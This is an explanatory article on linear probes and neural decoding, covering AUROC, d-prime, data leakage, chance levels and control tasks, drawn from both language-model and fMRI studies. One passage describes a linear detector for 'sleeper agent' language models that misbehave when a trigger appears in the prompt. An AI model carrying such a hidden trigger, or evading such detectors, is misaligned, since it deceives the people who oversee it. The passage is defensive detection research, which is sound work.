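# Confounds in linear probe accuracy: how to tell what a decoder's score says about a neural representation

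## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that a researcher trains on the internal activations of a neural network to predict a labelled property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a review. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs outside its training set, the researcher concludes that the activations carry information about that property. Neuroscientists use the same method, which they call decoding, to predict a stimulus, a task or a mental state from recordings of brain activity.

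Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two earlier studies, from 2015, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language software uses to represent words.

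*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes probes as now among the most widely used tools for studying the insides of networks. People use them to find the layer at which a property becomes readable, to audit a model for sensitive information and to detect hidden behaviour. According to the survey, high accuracy shows that a property is decodable, which is a reason to run a causal experiment but does not replace one.

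### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each number in that list is the activation of one unit, and the whole list, for one input at one layer, is the activation vector h.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for every token position. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Leaving aside some rescaling between the parts, the vector after layer ℓ is therefore a running sum:

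h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the embedding of the token. This running sum is the residual stream, and it is a common place to attach a probe. No operation in it singles out individual coordinates, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a property may lie along any direction in the space, spread thinly over many units. That is the reason for weighting all the coordinates together instead of hunting for one telltale unit. The sum has another consequence that matters later: whatever an early layer writes into it can stay there whether or not any later layer makes use of it.

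### Training and scoring a probe

For a yes-or-no property, the probe has a bias b and a vector w with one weight per coordinate of the activation h. It computes a score s = w·h + b and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 and p is about 0.67, so the probe predicts "yes". For more than two classes, a softmax function replaces the logistic function, and for a numerical property, the raw score is the prediction.

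Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probabilities of the correct labels on a set of labelled examples. Alain and Bengio point out that this is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The probe can still overfit the training examples, since a probe on a large model has thousands of weights. The researcher therefore scores the probe on examples that were not used in training.

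Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold as well as on the direction w. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. With the threshold at 0.5, accuracy is five out of six. If the threshold moves to 0.95, every example is classified as negative, so accuracy falls to 50% while AUROC stays at 0.89.

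Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested in 2024 on "sleeper agents", language models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was about as simple as a linear readout can be, with w set to the mean activation on one small set of prompts minus the mean on a contrasting set. The prompts could be as generic as a question about doing something dangerous, answered yes or no. The detector distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

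### d-prime

Accuracy and AUROC both flatten out near 100%, which makes them awkward for comparing conditions. d-prime, written d′ in formulas, has no such ceiling. It is the distance between the two class means along the readout direction, divided by the within-class standard deviation:

d′ = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activation vectors of the two classes and Σ is their shared covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary, singly and together, among examples of one class. The direction that makes d′ largest is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), known as Fisher's linear discriminant. It gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary a great deal for other reasons. With that choice

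d′² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

a formula that *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) applies to network activations. The same discriminant serves for populations of neurons in *Interpretation of Correlated Neural Variability from Models of Feed-Forward and Recurrent Circuits* (2017).

If the two classes are equally likely and Gaussian with the same covariance, accuracy can be calculated from d′. Scores along the readout direction then form two normal distributions of equal width, with means d′ standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between them, d′/2 standard deviations from each mean, so an example falls on the correct side with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. AUROC is Φ(d′/√2) because it compares one example from each class, and the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of a single score.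 The variance doubles in the same way in the task in *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (2026), where the decoder must pick which of two intervals contained the target.

| d-prime | Best accuracy, Φ(d′/2) | AUROC, Φ(d′/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 |

Under these assumptions, no classifier can beat the linear one. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the general optimal rule for two Gaussian classes. Its quadratic term is half the difference between the two inverse covariance matrices, so it vanishes when the covariances match. When the covariances differ, the best boundary is curved. In the extreme case, where two classes share a mean and differ only in spread, d′ is 0 and any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, though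 a curved boundary might separate the classes well. Real activations are only roughly Gaussian, so the table is a rough guide to sizes, and accuracy still needs to be measured.

### Decoding a brain

The best-known early demonstration of linear decoding in the human brain is Kamitani and Tong's *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (2005). Four people viewed striped patterns, called gratings, in eight orientations spaced 22.5 degrees apart, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, called voxels, 3 mm on a side. A voxel of this size contains roughly 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, while the columns of cells that share an orientation preference are less than about half a millimetre across in monkeys. Many researchers had assumed that a voxel's signal would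 average out the differences between columns.

Each grating flashed on and off for a 16-second trial, with its stripes shifted at random so that no single point of the image revealed the orientation. Each person saw every orientation 20 to 24 times. The input to the decoder was the average response of each voxel during the trial, typically for 400 voxels from the first two visual areas, V1 and V2. The decoder had eight detectors, one per orientation, and the detector with the highest output gave the prediction. Each detector computed a weighted sum of the voxel responses, as a linear probe does, using weights from a linear support vector machine. Kamitani and Tong trained the decoder on all scanning runs but one and tested it on the run left out, repeating this for each run. The typical error (root mean square) was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees for the four people, compared with 52.8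 for guessing. A decoder trained on one day still worked on the same person more than a month later.

Individual voxels had only faint preferences, and d′ makes it easy to see why that was enough. If 400 voxels vary independently and each has a d′ of 0.1 between two orientations, one voxel alone supports 52% accuracy. Squared d′ values add up across independent voxels, so the whole set reaches √(400 × 0.01) = 2, or 84%. (These are illustrative numbers, and correlations between voxels can push the total up or down.)

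Kamitani and Tong decoded orientation accurately, but the signal could have come from a confound, which is anything other than the claimed representation that could produce the same accuracy. They tested for several, starting with eye movements, which might differ with orientation. They showed different gratings on the left and right at once. Activity in each half of the brain predicted the grating on the opposite side with 96.1% accuracy and the other grating with 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A movement of both eyes could hardly explain this difference. They also removed any general preference for lines radiating from the centre of gaze, and the average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees.

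Researchers agreed that orientation could be decoded from voxels in V1, but they disputed for years what signal the decoder was using. One explanation was that each voxel samples the fine orientation columns unevenly. The other was that the decoder picks up a coarse map of preferences stretching across the whole of V1. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) found neighbouring voxels with reliably opposite preferences, which a coarse map cannot fully explain. *Framing orientation selectivity* (de Lange and Ekman, 2018) still described the debate as continuing.

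Kamitani and Tong also removed differences in mean activity between patterns, and decoding was just as good. This check involves the distinction between a pattern's content and its gain. An activity pattern's content is the differences between inputs that it distinguishes and the directions along which it does so, regardless of its overall size. Gain is a factor that multiplies activity. It is uniform if it is the same for all units and axis-wise if it differs between them. Going from (2, 4, 6) to (4, 8, 12) is a uniform gain of 2, while going from (2, 4, 6) to (6, 4, 2) keeps the size and changes the pattern. A weighted sum can tell the members of either pair apart, so accuracy alone does not show which kind of difference the decoder used.

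### Two meanings of noise

The denominator of d′ is often called noise, a word that means different things in the two fields. When a person sees the same grating twice, the recordings differ, partly because the scanner is imprecise and partly because the brain is never in quite the same state. In these recordings, noise is the variation between trials of the same stimulus. Averaging trials reduces it. If the trials are independent, the mean of four has half the standard deviation of a single trial, so a d′ of 1 becomes 2 and the best possible accuracy rises from 69% to 84%.

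A trained network run without random components gives the same activation for the same input every time, so averaging repeats changes nothing. Activations within a class vary because the class contains many different inputs, such as long and short positive reviews of films and restaurants. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses this spread in the ratio, dividing the distance between two category means by the standard deviation common to the categories. Two single inputs have no such spread, so any difference between their activations would separate them perfectly. *Beyond Activation Alignment*, which compares an input with a slightly altered copy, therefore has to assign the two activations a covariance to make d′ meaningful.

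In a network, then, the "noise" depends partly on the researcher's choice of dataset. A probe dataset of short film reviews will usually have less within-class spread than one that mixes lengths and subjects. If the class means are equally far apart in both, the film reviews will give a higher d′ even though the network is the same.

### Four claims that rest on one number

Belinkov found that studies took good probe performance as a sign of a representation's quality, its readability, or the extractability of its information, often without defining any of these terms. It helps to separate four claims: that the property can be read out linearly, that it results from training, that it is a prominent part of the representation, and that the network uses it.

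Held-out accuracy from a sound test directly supports only the claim that information can be read out linearly, which concerns the format of the information more than its presence. No layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, yet Alain and Bengio found that probe error on the image classes in ResNet-50, a standard vision network, fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they tested. The later layers had rearranged the information so that a weighted sum could extract it. Kamitani and Tong had earlier found a similar effect. Their linear detectors could not tell the orientation of gratings from raw pixels, but succeeded when the pixels first passed through nonlinear orientation filters. They also kept the decoder linear because a flexible one could have built such filters itself, and its success would then have reflected the decoder.

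A low score is weak evidence that a network lacks the information, because the network may encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, discuss a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The two labels carry the same information once you know whose turn it is, but the network encoded only the second along a linear direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

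Whether training put the property there needs a comparison with a network that has had no training. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training began, its random layers alone brought the probe's error down from 8% to 2%. A researcher who saw only the 2% might have credited it to learning. (A related worry, that the probe did the learning itself, is the reason for control tasks with randomly assigned labels.)

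A property's prominence is the share of the variation in the activations that it accounts for. This can't be read from d′, which is the ratio of the distance between the class means to the within-class standard deviation. Suppose two class means are 0.2 apart along one axis, with a within-class standard deviation of 0.05. Then d′ is 4 and accuracy is about 98%. If the activations also vary along a second axis with a standard deviation of 10, the axis that carries the property accounts for only about one part in 8,000 of the total variance. A decodable property can also be prominent. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that their detector worked because triggered and untriggered inputs formed clusters so far apart that many directions would separate them. If they are right, the AUROC of 0.99 is little evidence that the chosen direction has anything to do with danger.

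Most readers want to know whether the network uses the information a probe decodes, and this is the claim that probe accuracy supports least. The probe is fitted after the network has finished training, and the fitting doesn't involve the network's output. The residual stream can hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. Belinkov describes experiments in which he and two colleagues made a property useless for the task a network was learning and found that probes could still predict it from the activations. Philosophers have made a similar general argument against inferring representation from decoding. To support the claim that the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation and observing what happens to the output.

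## Setting up the probe and its chance level

To test a probe, a researcher has to decide which examples count as independent, which token's activations to read, how to split the data, how to choose a layer, and what score to expect by chance. A mistake in any of these can produce high accuracy from activations that contain no information about the property.

### Counting independent examples

With n independent test examples and a true accuracy of p, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 75% and n = 100, that is 4.3 percentage points, so about 90% of scores should fall within 7 points of the true accuracy. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found larger errors in brain-imaging data, about ±10 points for 100 samples. One reason is that trials from the same person or scanning run resemble each other, so 100 of them provide less information than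 100 independent trials.

Probe datasets are usually larger, but their examples are often related too. Suppose a researcher writes 20 templates, such as "The capital of X is Y", and fills each one in 50 ways to get 1,000 sentences. If the probe is right about one sentence from a template, it is more likely to be right about the others. If ρ is the correlation between the probe's outcomes on two sentences from the same template, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of examples as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of sentences and m is the number per template. With ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 sentences count as about 93 independent ones. The same applies to a probe that reads every token of a document, since tokens from one document are not independent.

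Accuracy can also be misleading when one class's examples average more measurements than the other's. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an fMRI experiment in which people pressed a button with the left index finger 12 times per scanning run and with the right 3 times. The analysis reduced each run to one pattern per finger, so the two classes had equal numbers of examples, but the right-hand patterns were noisier. A linear classifier's results then seemed to show information about the finger in large regions across the brain within two seconds of the press, before blood flow could have responded. When each pattern came from 12 presses, no cluster of voxels in that time window was significant after correction for multiple tests. A probe dataset has a similar imbalance if the researcher averages activations over all the tokens of each text and one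 class has shorter texts.

### Which token to read

The researcher has to pick a token position as well as a layer. In a language model that generates text from left to right, the representation at each position can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Researchers often choose the last token of the prompt because its representation can include information from the whole prompt.

If the model writes out its answer, the probe should read a token before the answer appears, because otherwise it may simply pick up the answer word. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a model evaluate nested true-or-false expressions step by step in a fixed format. They read the last token of fixed strings, such as the colon after "Result", which comes just before the answer. The strings also gave them matching positions in responses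 of different lengths.

Probe scores from different token positions are not interchangeable. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes to detect sentiment and spam at the last prompt token and at three later points in the model's continuation. Accuracy fell from 94.6% at the last prompt token to 87.7% at the twentieth generated token, even among texts whose continuation was the same across the runs Khatri compared.

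### Why training accuracy means little

A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit any labels at all. Take N points in d dimensions, placed so that any d of them (or all of them, if there are fewer) are linearly independent, as randomly scattered points almost always are. There are 2^N ways to divide them into two labelled classes. According to a theorem of Thomas Cover, the fraction of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

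2^(1−N) × Σ C(N−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d−1,

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1.

The proof adds one point at a time, with L(N, d) denoting the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in one way, or in two ways if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through that point removes one dimension, so L(N, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. Therefore L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1). The same rule generates Pascal's triangle, which is why the formula contains binomial coefficients.

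The fraction equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. When N = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, and getting at most d−1 heads is as likely as getting at least d, so the fraction is one half.

For four points in a plane, the formula gives (1 + 3)/8 = 1/2, or 8 of the 16 labellings. A bias term works like one extra dimension, which raises the fraction to (1 + 3 + 3)/8 = 7/8, or 14 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings the probe cannot fit are those that put opposite corners in the same class.

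In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a probe without a bias can separate every labelling of up to 4,096 examples. It can separate 98% of labellings of 8,000 examples, exactly half at 8,192, and about 1% at 8,400. A researcher with 2,000 training examples could therefore replace the labels with coin tosses and still reach 100% training accuracy. A strong penalty on the weights may prevent this, but the training score would still depend on the number of dimensions and the strength of the penalty as much as on the property being probed.

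Chun and colleagues had only 256 examples per task, well inside this range. Besides training probes, they calculated the smallest number of random dimensions in which the two classes remain separable. By Cover's count, 256 scattered points with random labels would need about 128 dimensions, and well-separated classes need fewer. This measure requires no training or data split. They found that the classes for one step of the reasoning became much easier to separate just before the model wrote that step's answer and harder again soon after, while probe accuracy stayed high for much longer.

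### Splitting the data without leakage

Held-out accuracy avoids the problem of memorized labels only if the test examples are really new. Suppose 30% of the test examples have near-copies in the training set. If the probe gets all of these right and 60% of the others, its reported accuracy is 72%, although it would score 60% on new examples.

Shared templates cause a subtler form of leakage. If every sentence built on "It is well known that…" is true, a probe can learn to recognize the template and score well on test sentences that use it. Shared vocabulary also causes leakage, because a probe may learn that sentences about Paris tend to be true in this dataset.

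The effect can be large in brain recordings. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) analyzed scalp recordings (electroencephalography, or EEG) from ten people looking at faces and ten others looking at houses. A linear classifier distinguished face trials from house trials with 82.4% accuracy. To remove the difference in what people had seen, they then regrouped the participants into two classes, each with five people who had seen faces and five who had seen houses. Accuracy still averaged 78.5% over 1,000 such regroupings. Most of the original score came from recognizing individual people, whose trials appeared in both the training and test sets.

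The remedy is a group-wise split, in which the researcher assigns all examples from the same person, template or source document to either the training set or the test set. If examples can share two things, such as a template and a name, both need to be new in the test set. For example, 20 templates and 100 names make 2,000 sentences. Holding out 4 templates and 20 names leaves 1,280 sentences for training and 80 for testing. The researcher has to discard the other 640, which combine a training template with a held-out name or the reverse. This loses almost a third of the data, but the researcher can then test whether the probe has learned something beyond the particular wording.

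Khatri removed duplicates from the spam dataset and then split the messages by a hash, a number computed from each message's text, so that every run used the same split. This method can separate near-copies, because changing one word changes the hash. A researcher can keep messages from the same template together by hashing the template's name instead.

### Choosing the layer and the penalty

A researcher who probes every layer and reports the best test score will overstate the accuracy. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 200 independent examples. Each observed score has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The largest of 32 independent normal draws averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would score about 76.7%. Trying four token positions at each layer makes 128 candidates and raises the expected best score to about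 78%. With 2,000 test examples and 32 layers, the overstatement shrinks to 2.1 points.

These figures are upper estimates, because the layers share their test examples and much of their residual stream, so their errors are correlated. Selecting the best of many scores can still give a result well above chance when the expected accuracy is at chance. Varoquaux took fMRI recordings of a person viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. The best of almost 50 ordinary decoding pipelines, which differed in classifier, smoothing and number of voxels, scored 52% with all twelve sessions, 57% with six and 71% with four.

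To avoid this, the researcher divides the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping each group within a single set. They train the probes on the training set, use the validation scores to choose the layer and position, and run the chosen probe once on the test set. In the 32-layer example, the chosen probe's validation score would still be about 76.7%, but its test score would average 70%.

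The strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small, must be chosen in the same way, and the best value also depends on the scale of the activations. When data are too scarce for three sets, researchers use nested cross-validation. An outer loop holds out one part of the data at a time for testing, and an inner loop chooses the settings by cross-validation on the rest. Stehr, Garcia and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimizing multivariate pattern classification in rapid event-related designs* that most fMRI studies instead leave the classifier's regularisation setting at its default value. This may lower accuracy, but it leaks no information from the test set if the researcher fixed the value before seeing any test scores. Any other step that learns from the data, such as rescaling the units or selecting the most informative ones, must also use only the training examples.

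### Which score to report

If 90% of the examples are negative, a probe that always predicts "negative" has an accuracy of 90%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is 50%, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Accuracy can mislead even when the classes are the same size. Suppose two classes have the same mean score, but one has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 1. A threshold 0.2 above the mean correctly classifies 98% of the narrow class and 42% of the wide one, so accuracy is 70% even though AUROC is 0.5. A linear classifier can exploit a difference in noise this way, like the one between the left and right button presses. Reporting both accuracy and AUROC would reveal the problem.

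A researcher who only needs to know whether two classes differ at all may do better without a classifier. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that tests based on accuracy miss real differences more often than standard multivariate tests. One cause they examined is that accuracy is discrete. With 20 test examples it can take only 21 values, and a small shift in the activations may not change any predictions.

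### Finding the chance level

For two equally common classes, the theoretical chance level is 50%, but accuracy on a small test set can differ greatly from 50% by chance. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) trained classifiers on random noise and obtained accuracies of 70% and more with small samples. They also tabulated the accuracy a two-class decoder must exceed to be significantly above chance, assuming that the number of correct answers is binomially distributed.

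| Test examples | Threshold for p < 0.05 | Threshold for p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 85% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 58% | 65% |
| 200 | 56% | 61% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 57% |

A score exactly at the threshold does not pass, because a guesser has a 5.8% chance of getting 14 or more right out of 20. The table also assumes independent examples and a single fixed classifier. If 1,000 templated sentences carry only as much information as 93 independent ones, the threshold rises from about 53% to about 58%. If 32 layers carry no information and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

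Cross-validation violates the binomial test's independence assumption because the training sets overlap. *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends a binomial test without cross-validation and a permutation test with it. In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis, including the training and the choice of layer, and records the accuracy. Doing this many times gives the distribution of scores expected when labels and activations are unrelated. If b of M shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(M + 1), so a real score higher than all 99 shuffled scores has p = 0.01.

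This procedure also deals with unequal classes. With 80% negatives, a probe that guesses in proportion to the class sizes is right 68% of the time, and one that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. A theoretical calculation can't tell which of these a probe with no information will resemble, but shuffling its labels and retraining it will. (Control tasks also use random labels, but they answer a different question.)

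The shuffling has to follow the way the labels were originally assigned. If each template has both true and false versions, the researcher can shuffle labels within templates. If each template has only one label, all examples from a template must change label together. Jamalabadi and colleagues compared two ways of shuffling on EEG recordings of people memorizing ten digits and ten letters, each shown many times. When they shuffled individual trials, the classifier's accuracy was significant in 16 of 38 recording sessions. Only 11 of those remained significant when all trials of the same digit or letter kept a common label. In the other five, the classifier may have recognized some particular characters rather than a general difference between digits and letters.

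Group-wise shuffling needs enough groups to produce a small p-value. With six templates, three per class, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, but only 10 are distinct because swapping the two labels throughout leaves accuracy unchanged. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.1, however many sentences each template has.

Slow changes during a recording also create groups by making neighbouring trials resemble each other. Bressler, Ciarlo and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze*, found that head movement, slow signal drift and a fixed order of conditions can all inflate fMRI decoding. They used the brain's fluid-filled ventricles as a control region. *Potential for false positive results from multi-voxel pattern analysis* describes above-chance decoding of objects from white matter, where no object processing should take place, and recommends comparing a region's accuracy with that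 of a control region.

### Scores below chance

Cross-validated accuracy on two balanced classes sometimes falls well below the 50% expected from guessing. The simplest case is a classifier that always predicts the more common class in its training set. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, holding out one positive leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives for training, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative". Holding out a negative causes the opposite error, so leave-one-out accuracy is 0%.

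Görgen and colleagues show how a careful design can produce the same result. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. To cancel any effect of order, A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. Suppose the conditions don't affect the brain signal, which is always 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second. Both conditions then have a mean of 15, and a t-test correctly shows no difference between them.

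A decoder that leaves out one run at a time gets every trial wrong. If the left-out run has A first, the training runs contain A values of 10, 20 and 20 and B values of 20, 10 and 10. The decoder learns that high values mean A, but in the test run A is 10 and B is 20. Leaving out two runs at a time, one of each order, brings accuracy back to 50%. Choosing the order at random for each run gives 50% only on average, since single experiments in this example score 0%, 75% or 100%.

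The same could happen to a language-model probe. Suppose the activations reflect sentence length, and the true sentence is longer than the false one in half the templates and shorter in the other half. If the researcher leaves out one template at a time, most of the remaining templates always have the opposite length difference to the one left out.

Small samples can push scores down without any such design. The mean of a class over the full dataset is fixed, so if the test examples average above it, the training examples must average below it. When the real difference between classes is tiny, the difference measured in the training set can therefore be the reverse of the one in the test set. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (2016) reports that with small samples and weak effects, cross-validated accuracies have a skewed distribution that can reach far below chance.

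A probe score of 20% is a sign that something links the training and test sets, so a researcher should not reverse the predictions and report 80%. To find the link, Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on design variables in place of the recorded data. In their example, decoding from the condition itself gave 100%, from the run number 50%, and from the trial order 0%, which identified trial order as the cause. A researcher can run this check before collecting any data.

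### Numerical precision and batch size

The same text can produce slightly different activations on different runs, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of additions affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 257 is not representable and rounds down to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order when the batch size, the number of texts they process together, changes.

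Khatri trained 768 linear and nonlinear probes on activations from three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on activations computed with a different batch size (4, 8 or 16) or numerical precision (16-bit or 32-bit). At the last prompt token, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. When Khatri compared individual predictions separately, 0.076% changed. By comparison, for a probe with 85% accuracy, the standard deviation from sampling alone is 1.1 points on the larger test set, which has 1,066 examples.

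Predictions were less stable for generated text, mainly because the text changed. A tiny rounding difference can change the next token, and everything after it may then differ. With bfloat16, changing the batch size led to a different twentieth generated token in 25% of cases. Across all configurations, 12.9% of predictions at the twentieth token changed when the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% when it had not. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no predictions.

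Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy because new errors and corrected ones nearly cancelled out. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 points, while 2.76% of predictions changed. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often two runs agree on individual examples. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points, so the ranking of examples was almost unaffected. The tests used two fairly easy tasks and small batches, and a probe with many examples close to its threshold could be more sensitive.

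In float16, another 16-bit format with a smaller range, the activations of Gemma-3-4B exceeded the largest number the format can represent, and every value in the three deeper layers tested became invalid. A researcher should check for invalid values before training a probe, extract all the activations in one configuration, and report that configuration.

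## Telling the network's work from the probe's

A probe that scores above chance on new examples has picked up something from the activations, but it has also learned from its own labelled examples. Suppose a network's activations recorded only which word it was reading. A probe could learn from its training set that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" usually a verb, and then score well on new sentences containing those words. It would have learned the parts of speech from its training labels, using the activations only to identify each word.

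### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. They built a matching control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
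2. Draw one tag at random for each distinct word, using the tag frequencies of the real data.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with its random tag, whatever the context. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence, in both the training and test sets.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

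selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Memorizing helps on the test set because the same words occur there. In a permutation test, the labels are shuffled, so nothing the probe learns from the training set helps on the test set. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose words occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

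Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that combine each word with its context. They compared linear probes with MLP probes, which have a hidden layer and can learn curved boundaries. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
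| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. On the control task, the large MLP memorized arbitrary tags nearly as well as it had learned the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

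Linear probes memorize too, as the 71.2% shows. If every occurrence of a word had the same activation vector, each distinct word would count as a single point, however many sentences the dataset contained. By Cover's formula, a probe in 4,096 dimensions could then fit almost any yes-or-no labelling of 5,000 words.

The two probes also made different errors. The MLP often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had detected separate signs of a plural and a proper noun and combined them itself.

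The results were less clear on a second task, in which the probe had to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control task attached each distinct word at random to itself, the first word or the last word. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. Its accuracy on the real task was 3.3 points lower than the MLP's, and some of that gap may reflect real syntactic information that ELMo encodes nonlinearly.

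### Choosing what gets a random label

A control task measures memorization only if the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Words do, but whole sentences usually don't, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend the method to sentence-level properties. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) illustrates the difference with probes of the Pythia language models. Its control probe can score highly by memorizing words that appear in both sets, but memorizing training sequences does not help when none of them appear in the test set.

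When each input occurs only once, control accuracy stays near chance however much the probe can memorize, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, probed a vision-language model for its answers to 191 multiple-choice questions and gave each question a random letter as its control label. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model was about to answer and below 10 points at an earlier position. But each question occurred only once, so this comparison is close to a single round of a permutation test. The comparison also favored the real task, because the control letters were equally likely while 71 of the 191 real answers were A. A probe that always answered A would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control labels, giving a selectivity of 12 points without using any information from the activations.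 The probe scored 49–69% at the answering position, well above 37%, so that finding still holds. Drawing the control labels from the real label frequencies, as Hewitt and Liang did, avoids this imbalance.

Two other studies from 2026 adapt the control to what their probes could exploit. In *Refit the Probe*, the probes decode a running state, such as the parity (odd or even) of the sequence so far. The control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves any link between a label and its position. Control accuracy for parity stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

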